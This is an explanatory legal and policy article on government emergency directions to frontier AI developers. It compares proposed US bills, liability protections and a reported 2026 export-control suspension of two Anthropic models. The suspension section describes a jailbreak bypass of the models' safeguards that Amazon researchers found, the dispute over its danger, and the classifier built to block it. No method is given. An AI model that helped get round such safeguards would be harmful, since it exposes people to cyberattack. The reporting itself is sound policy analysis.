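# Emergency directions to AI developers and legal protection for obeying them

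## What is an emergency direction, and how can it conflict with a developer's safety policy?

An emergency direction is a binding instruction from a public authority to a named company to act, or to stop acting, at once because of a serious danger. In AI, the company would be a frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose models. The direction might require it to shut down a model, cut off some of the model's users or fix a dangerous fault. American bills call this an "order".

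Leading frontier developers have also made promises of their own in published safety policies, which describe how they test their models for severe risks, how they limit those risks and when they will hold a model back. These policies generally put care before speed, so an emergency direction that demands speed may order a company to do today what it has promised not to do for another two weeks. Some of these promises are now legally binding, so the company can face penalties whether it obeys the direction or refuses.

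### How it differs from a regulation, a fine and a request

In July 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would create such a power. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The order would have to name the developer and the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger and set a timeline for compliance. It would bind the developer as soon as officials served it. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a comparable power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident such as a loss of control over a model.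 Neither bill is law, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Ordinary regulation works more slowly than an emergency order and applies to a whole class of companies. The FRONTIER Act provides for this kind of regulation too. An Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety policies through the usual federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final rule. If the Under Secretary later changed the size thresholds that decide which companies the Act covers, the change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A developer has time to read such a rule, object to it and revise its own procedures. An emergency order leaves little time for this, and if the danger is close enough, the Secretary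 could issue one without prior notice.

An emergency direction changes what a company does next, whereas a fine punishes it for something it has already done. A developer that disobeys a direction can be fined. The FRONTIER Act sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets a maximum of $20 million a day.

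An informal request carries no legal duty, though a company can find it hard to tell one from an order. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and in the same month asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. That month the President also signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their models for review before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly report on Washington policy. A request is hard to dismiss when the government has just used export controls against another company. Still, a developer that departs from its safety policy at an official's request appears to have done so by choice, which will make it harder to argue later that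 the law required it.

### What a published safety policy contains

Safety policies began as voluntary commitments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and to limit those risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The 2025 edition compares twelve policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, these policies have served as a foundation for regulation around the world.

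The twelve policies differ a good deal, but most have several elements in common. Nine of them, by METR's count, set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the top tier for cyber offence if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. Nine policies also specify when the company must test, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. All twelve describe safeguards on the released model, and nine commit the company to stop a release if a dangerous ability appears before adequate safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added measures that reduce the risk.

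An emergency direction will usually arrive in the middle of an incident, so incident response matters here even though it is not on METR's list of common elements. OpenAI keeps a separate plan for detecting an incident, judging its severity, containing it and reporting it to the authorities. OpenAI says a warning from a regulator is one way it may first learn of an incident.

Every policy that METR compared also contains rules for changing it. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees material changes, and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a stricter order, in which the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting a separate oversight trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

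The consequences of breaking a safety policy used to depend largely on the company that wrote it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the promised three-month interval ended (Anthropic, 2026). It disclosed the lapse, judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. Since 1 January 2026, however, a California statute has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

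Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) similarly published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May as its legal framework in California, and its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach. The legal weight of a promise to test for two weeks may therefore depend on which of a company's documents contains it.

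### The 24-hour patch

For example, a developer's published policy might commit it to completing a two-week test for dangerous capabilities before releasing any modified model. If someone then discovers a fault that lets the developer's already released model help attackers, the regulator might order a patched version within 24 hours, which the developer cannot release without breaking its policy.

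Both instructions are reasonable. The developer promised the test because a change that repairs one fault can introduce another, and the regulator wants the patch now because attackers can use the faulty model while it stays in service. But the test will still have thirteen days to run when the 24 hours are up, so the developer must either release the patch and break its policy or finish the test and break the order.

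No emergency order can yet be issued under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill sets out penalties for disobeying one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says a developer would face daily penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with its own framework, and up to $10 million per violation for disobeying an emergency order. Thirteen days of disobedience could cost $130 million. Most companies would presumably obey, and then face the smaller penalty and any claims from people harmed by the untested patch.

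A developer could try to avoid that choice by taking the model offline for two weeks of testing. That would comply with its policy but not with this order, which requires a patched version. Withdrawal would satisfy an order that only suspended the model, which is the kind the FRONTIER Act mainly provides for. Even under that Act, the Secretary could forbid release without specified safeguards, which comes close to an order to patch if the company wants to keep its product on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act is worded more loosely and would let the Secretary order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which seems wide enough to include a patch.

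The developer could also repair the fault without changing the model itself. Developers often run classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers, alongside a model, and they can also change the model's standing instructions. In 2024, Anthropic planned for both as quick responses to newly discovered ways around its safeguards. Whether adding a classifier creates a "modified model" depends on how the policy defines the term. If the definition covers only changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the two-week rule does not apply.

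The company might also amend the policy, perhaps within 24 hours if its board agreed. But customers and regulators who had relied on the two-week test would still lose it, and they might well question the value of the company's promise.

Real policies can also be less rigid than the one in the example. OpenAI allows lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. Anthropic may depart from the safeguards described in its risk reports if it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations. The 24-hour patch is the hard case because the wording allows no such flexibility. The fix counts as a modified model, the test takes the full two weeks, and the order requires release.

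### Four kinds of protection

Suppose the developer obeys and releases the patch on time, but the untested model has a second fault that destroys a customer's business records. An enforcement authority may then seek a penalty for the breach of the safety policy, and the customer may sue for the lost records. The law could protect the developer in four ways, and each would allocate the loss differently.

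The legislature can provide that obeying an emergency direction is not a violation of the duty to follow the policy. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar rule for a different purpose, under which a trivial violation that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it "is not considered a violation". Under a rule like this for emergency directions, the developer owes no penalty, but the rule does not change who bears the loss of the records under other law, and that may be the developer. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour when it depends on stated conditions. A broader safe harbour can also exclude liability to the customer.

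With **a defence in court**, the enforcer or the customer can still bring a case, and the developer has to prove the facts that excuse it, for instance that the order was real and that the developer did no more than the order required. The FRONTIER Act treats outside auditors of safety policies in much the same way. An auditor loses its licence if a model it verified falls short on safety, unless it shows that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy. The customer bears the loss if the developer proves its defence; otherwise the developer does.

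An **immunity** bars the claim itself. The bill would give the same auditors immunity from all claims for loss from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the auditor caused by wilful misconduct, and the injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply. If the developer had an immunity this broad, the customer would bear the loss of the records even if the developer had written the patch carelessly.

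Under an **indemnity**, the customer sues the developer as usual and the government pays what the court awards, so taxpayers bear the loss. It is the only one of the four that can protect the developer without leaving the customer with the loss, and the only one that makes the government that gave the order pay.

Neither bill offers any of these to a developer for obeying an emergency order.

### What government may order, and who pays

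The 24-hour patch raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the government may order this developer to take this action, on this evidence and at this speed. The second is who pays if the developer obeys and someone is harmed, or if obeying breaks a legally enforceable promise. A legislature can answer these questions independently. For example, it could give officials sweeping powers without protecting developers, or give officials narrow powers and fully indemnify developers.

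In a proposal for federal legislation published in June, Anthropic (2026) sets out options for letting an agency require a developer, in extreme cases, to restrict access to a model already in use. In a separate part of the document, on the relation between federal and state law, Anthropic argues that complying with a federal regime should not by itself confer immunity or a safe harbour against state-law claims. That part covers compliance in general and does not address a company that caused harm because an official had ordered it to act within a day. Someone could accept the general principle and still want an exception for that case.

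Timing is another reason to keep the questions separate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lawsuit against an emergency order would not suspend it unless the court decided otherwise. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. In either case, the developer would have to act before learning whether the order was lawful. A court might strike down the order weeks after the developer released the patch, but that would not restore the customer's records.

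## What happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to comply before any court could examine the order, and within about five hours it had switched both models off for every customer in the world. The controls lasted 18 days. Legally, they were a licensing requirement under export-control law, but they worked as an emergency direction. No government had previously forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model from general use.

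### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who use it to defend their own systems. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

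Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

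Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A company source described a 1 pm call that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes three calls between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei defended the safeguards, while the officials pressed him to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to the company told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue.

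Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. According to a company source, the 90-minute deadline was set in the afternoon call and had passed before the written directive arrived, though some later accounts describe it as the time the directive allowed for compliance.

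### How dangerous was the fault?

Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the hacking abilities of the underlying model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

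Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an attack on one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response did not seem to match the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

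The test results come from the company, which had an interest in finding the fault minor. But on launch day, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a bypass that broadly unlocks a model's abilities. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether this contributed to the order (*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic maintained that nobody had yet found a complete universal jailbreak.

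The two sides also disagreed partly because Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had actually produced, while officials looked at what a wider breach could release. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could do the same tasks, since a wider breach of GPT-5.5 would release less. But Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, a rule that any gap in safeguards justifies withdrawal would keep every model of this strength off the market.

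The Commerce Department did not publish its evidence during the dispute, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says the same centre tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the reported finding makes it harder to guess what the evaluation contained.

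Suspicions about China may also have contributed to the order. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls some weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that organisation's access without needing the threat.

### What the directive required

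Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

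Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sees some factual basis for that risk, given the models' abilities, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

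Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement would last "until further notice". He explained how to apply for a licence, but public accounts of the letter mention no condition that Anthropic could meet to have the requirement lifted. Apart from the afternoon's phone calls, the company had no chance to answer the case against it before the order took effect. Kessler testified that a letter of this kind, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy.

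It is doubtful that the letter applied to ordinary use of the models. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under the department's rules, potential access to a technology does not alone count as releasing it.

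The government could argue that access may eventually give away much of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled "technology" because they contain information necessary to build or use cyberweapons. He called the government's authority plausible three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. Several lawyers who commented after publication were more critical. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

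### Why everyone lost access

The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve US citizens and lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign persons, so a large share of its customers could lawfully have kept both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in California as an export to that person's home country. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

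The company chose the only response that was certain to comply. That choice matters for liability because an American customer could argue that the law never required Anthropic to cut it off, and that Anthropic did so only because it had not built a way to tell its customers apart. Anthropic would reply that nobody could have built one in an evening. If Phillips-Robins is right about the drafting, even a foreign customer could make a similar argument. A legal protection limited to what an order strictly required might therefore not have covered Anthropic.

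### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), although some reports describe the listed users as government organisations. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

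On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then through the large cloud providers. Anthropic kept consulting the government about giving Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence.

Lutnick withdrew the requirement because Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms have not been disclosed and that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

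Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### Customers and the courts

Customers had no warning. Many could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned them to check their contracts and validation rules first (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, had also lost access.

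One customer, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government within two weeks. It filed its complaint on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The order directly targeted some of Legion's developers, who are Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that the law protects the models' outputs as informational material.

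MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion sued the government but not Anthropic, even though its complaint asserts a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an injunction. Neither remedy would compensate Legion for the lost weeks. The government withdrew the directive seven days after Legion filed, which removed most of what the court could have ordered. But the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so Legion can argue that the dispute is still live.

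Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. It was already in court with the government over an earlier dispute about military use of its models, but it did not join Legion's suit. There is no public sign that it brought its own challenge to the directive or asked the government for compensation.

It is also unclear what would have protected Anthropic if Legion had sued it instead. The parts of the three letters that journalists and lawyers have reported offer the company no immunity, indemnity or safe harbour, and the two provisions that Lutnick cited authorise export restrictions without allocating the resulting losses. Anthropic would have had to rely on its contracts and on general defences for a party that the law prevents from performing. Spencer Fane doubts that most contracts for AI services deal adequately with this situation. An 18-day suspension is longer than the brief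 outages for which customers usually receive credits, but it may be too short to let them terminate.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the process. Four representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. In August, five senators asked the administration how an affected company could submit evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns. In July, Kessler had told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process. The President had set up that process ten days before the directive.

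### Did obeying break Anthropic's safety policy?

The directive probably did not conflict with Anthropic's published safety policy, because the policy mainly restricts training and releasing dangerous models, and taking a model offline does neither. Anthropic objected that the recall was disproportionate and said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not say that compliance would breach its policy.

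The Friday phone calls came closer to a conflict. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A demand only for a fix within 90 minutes would have raised the same problem as the 24-hour patch, with even less time, but Anthropic could always withdraw the model. The company then had more than two weeks to build the classifier, and government testers examined it.

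A partial shutdown could have caused more trouble. If Anthropic had found a way to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, the order would still have locked out its foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these could include the researchers needed to fix the fault. Anthropic might then have been running a powerful model without some of the people who oversee it.

The settlement may matter more for future conflicts than the shutdown did. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to give officials early access to its most capable models. The first promise puts speed ahead of lengthy testing, which is roughly what an emergency direction would demand. The commitments in Lutnick's letter are harder to classify, because the public cannot read their full terms and the government can reimpose the controls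 if Anthropic breaches them. If one of these commitments required something that Anthropic's published policy forbids, customers and state regulators could not foresee the conflict.

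## Which emergency powers over AI developers exist today?

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a law written to let officials stop or repair a frontier model in an emergency. Either government would have to use a power made for another purpose, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. The European Union has powers written for AI, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce them against companies that make general-purpose models. The quickest of these powers depends on an apparent breach of the law, so it may not apply to a developer that has followed every rule but still released a dangerous model.

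### The American map in 2024

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys existing American powers that could help the government track and license AI hardware, the training of models and their release. It concludes that a full regime of that kind would need new legislation. It identifies the most promising existing sources of authority as the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. The paper appeared two years before anyone used one of the powers it surveyed to withdraw a model.

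They compiled a broad list that included some unlikely candidates, such as section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency. That word might cover computers and servers, which would make the section the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down a data centre. They thought the President was unlikely to use it.

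The memorandum was about permanent oversight, and a law that works well for that can be useless in an emergency. For example, a power to collect safety-test results from every developer lets officials learn a good deal about the industry but does not let them take a dangerous model offline. The ranking therefore needs some adjustment for emergencies, even before accounting for what has happened since 2024.

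### Export controls

Bullock and colleagues expected the government to make further use of export controls, and it did. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, then abandoned it in May before companies had to comply. The June 2026 directive went further by treating foreigners' use of a model as needing a licence.

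As the June letter showed, the department can act against a single company immediately, without a hearing or other agencies' agreement. It also doesn't have to show that disaster is close, so export control is the fastest power the US government has used on a frontier developer.

But a licence requirement can only block a transfer. The department cannot use it to order a company to retrain a model or install a new classifier, though it can bargain for such changes by attaching conditions to a licence or by lifting the requirement in return for promises, as it did with Anthropic. The requirement also covers only foreign persons, so it does not stop an American from misusing the model.

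Court review is narrow. Congress exempted the department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department acted unconstitutionally or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. It is much harder to argue that officials weighed the evidence badly, which is probably the argument a developer would most want to make.

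### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The declaration and the first order can come on the same day, and those affected have no right to be heard beforehand.

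The Act requires a foreign connection, which limits its use against a faulty model. The President could probably forbid a developer to serve a hostile government's laboratories or a foreign criminal group. An order withdrawing a model from American customers because of a domestic danger would be much harder to justify. The President also may not use the Act to regulate "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer could argue that this exception covers a model's written answers. The Act is mainly meant to control transactions, so it would be a poor basis for ordering a developer to write and release a patch.

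Courts can review an order but usually defer to the President on whether an emergency exists. Congress can end the emergency by passing a resolution, though the President can veto that resolution. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it.

The 1977 Act protects people from liability in court for anything they do or fail to do in good faith while relying on an order under it. For most of the period from 2001 to 2018, presidents used the Act to keep the export-control regulations in force because the older export statute had lapsed. Congress then passed a separate statute for those controls, so a developer that obeys an export letter today probably cannot rely on the 1977 Act's protection. A company's liability could therefore depend on which statute the official cites, even if the orders would affect its customers in much the same way.

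### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry could supply the armed forces. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes a power to demand information.

In 2024 the information power mattered most for AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act to make developers report their training plans and safety-test results, so Bullock and colleagues listed Title VII as already in use. President Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

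Title I then drew attention in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its models and defence officials threatened to invoke the Act if it refused. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

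Title I is the American power best suited to ordering a developer to do something rather than to stop doing something. For example, the government could place a priority contract for an urgent security fix to a model that federal agencies use. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may have only hours to accept or reject some emergency orders. The same rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and a developer might argue that a specially modified model falls under this exception. Wilful disobedience carries a maximum fine of $10,000, which is small for a large company, but it can also carry up to a year in prison.

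Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President can issue an order under Title I only if he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Scarcity is harder to show for software than for steel or vaccines, because a developer can copy software at almost no cost, though the computing power needed to run it can run short. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

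It is less clear whether Title I could authorize a shutdown. Critics of the Biden order argued that the Act covers production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious, but they were discussing a duty to report information, which is a much smaller step than taking a product off the market. The government also cannot use the Act to take the model. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

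Most of the Act is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for months at a time. The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap funding law that the President signed in early September. During a lapse, agencies cannot place new priority contracts, though Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says they can arguably still place orders under priority contracts already awarded. The clause that protects companies from liability for obeying has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes.

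### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Releasing a model with a known, serious fault might meet that test, and misdescribing the model's safeguards might count as deception.

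The Commission's procedure is too slow for an emergency. It issues a complaint, sets a hearing at least 30 days later and may eventually order the company to stop. The company can then appeal to a federal court. To act faster, the Commission has to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction, which can take days, and the judge decides whether the company must act.

That gives a developer more protection against a mistaken order than any other American power does. It also requires officials to show a court evidence of an actual or imminent violation of consumer law. A classified finding about a model's hacking ability would be an awkward basis for such a case.

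The remedies can require a company to act. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In principle, a court could order a developer to repair a safeguard, though judges are often reluctant to supervise technical work. Bullock and colleagues thought the Commission was unlikely to use its powers for licensing, and those powers look no better suited to a 24-hour deadline.

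### The European Union's powers over models

EU law distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, which are finished products, such as chatbots, that run on a model. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. The Commission's main power to make a developer change or withdraw a model is in Article 93 of the AI Act.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in Europe. It may also request that the developer take measures to reduce a risk, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

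The steps required beforehand depend on the measure. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after its evaluation of the model under Article 92 raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a severe risk across the EU. The evaluation could take a while, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays out the detailed procedure, lets evaluators ask for internal access, source code and model weights, and sets no deadline.

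Article 93 attaches no such condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall. The Commission need only consider the measure necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this means it could ask a developer to withdraw a model without evaluating it first, but would have to evaluate the same model before asking for a patch. A court might well read the conditions together to avoid that odd result. Either way, the Commission would have to act proportionately and respect the developer's right to be heard.

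The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests anything. This step is optional, so officials can skip it in an emergency. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A developer that resists a request under Article 93 still has some time, because the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, therefore adds a quicker route. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The list is open-ended, so the Commission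 could perhaps order a patch too.

The Commission can order interim measures only if there is a *prima facie* infringement, meaning the developer appears on first examination to have broken the AI Act. If a developer has tested its model properly, reported what it found and then discovered an entirely new danger, the Commission may have trouble identifying an infringement and would then have to use Article 93 instead.

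The regulation's legal basis is also in some doubt. The Commission adopted it under two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is more than a procedure and that only the EU's legislature could create it. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only lets it do so faster.

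### The European Union's powers over systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. It also gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law, such as YouTube and Google Search.

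A frontier developer's own chatbot normally falls in the first group. An assistant that a separate software company builds on the same model stays under national authorities unless it is part of a designated platform. The first group also excludes systems for several sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

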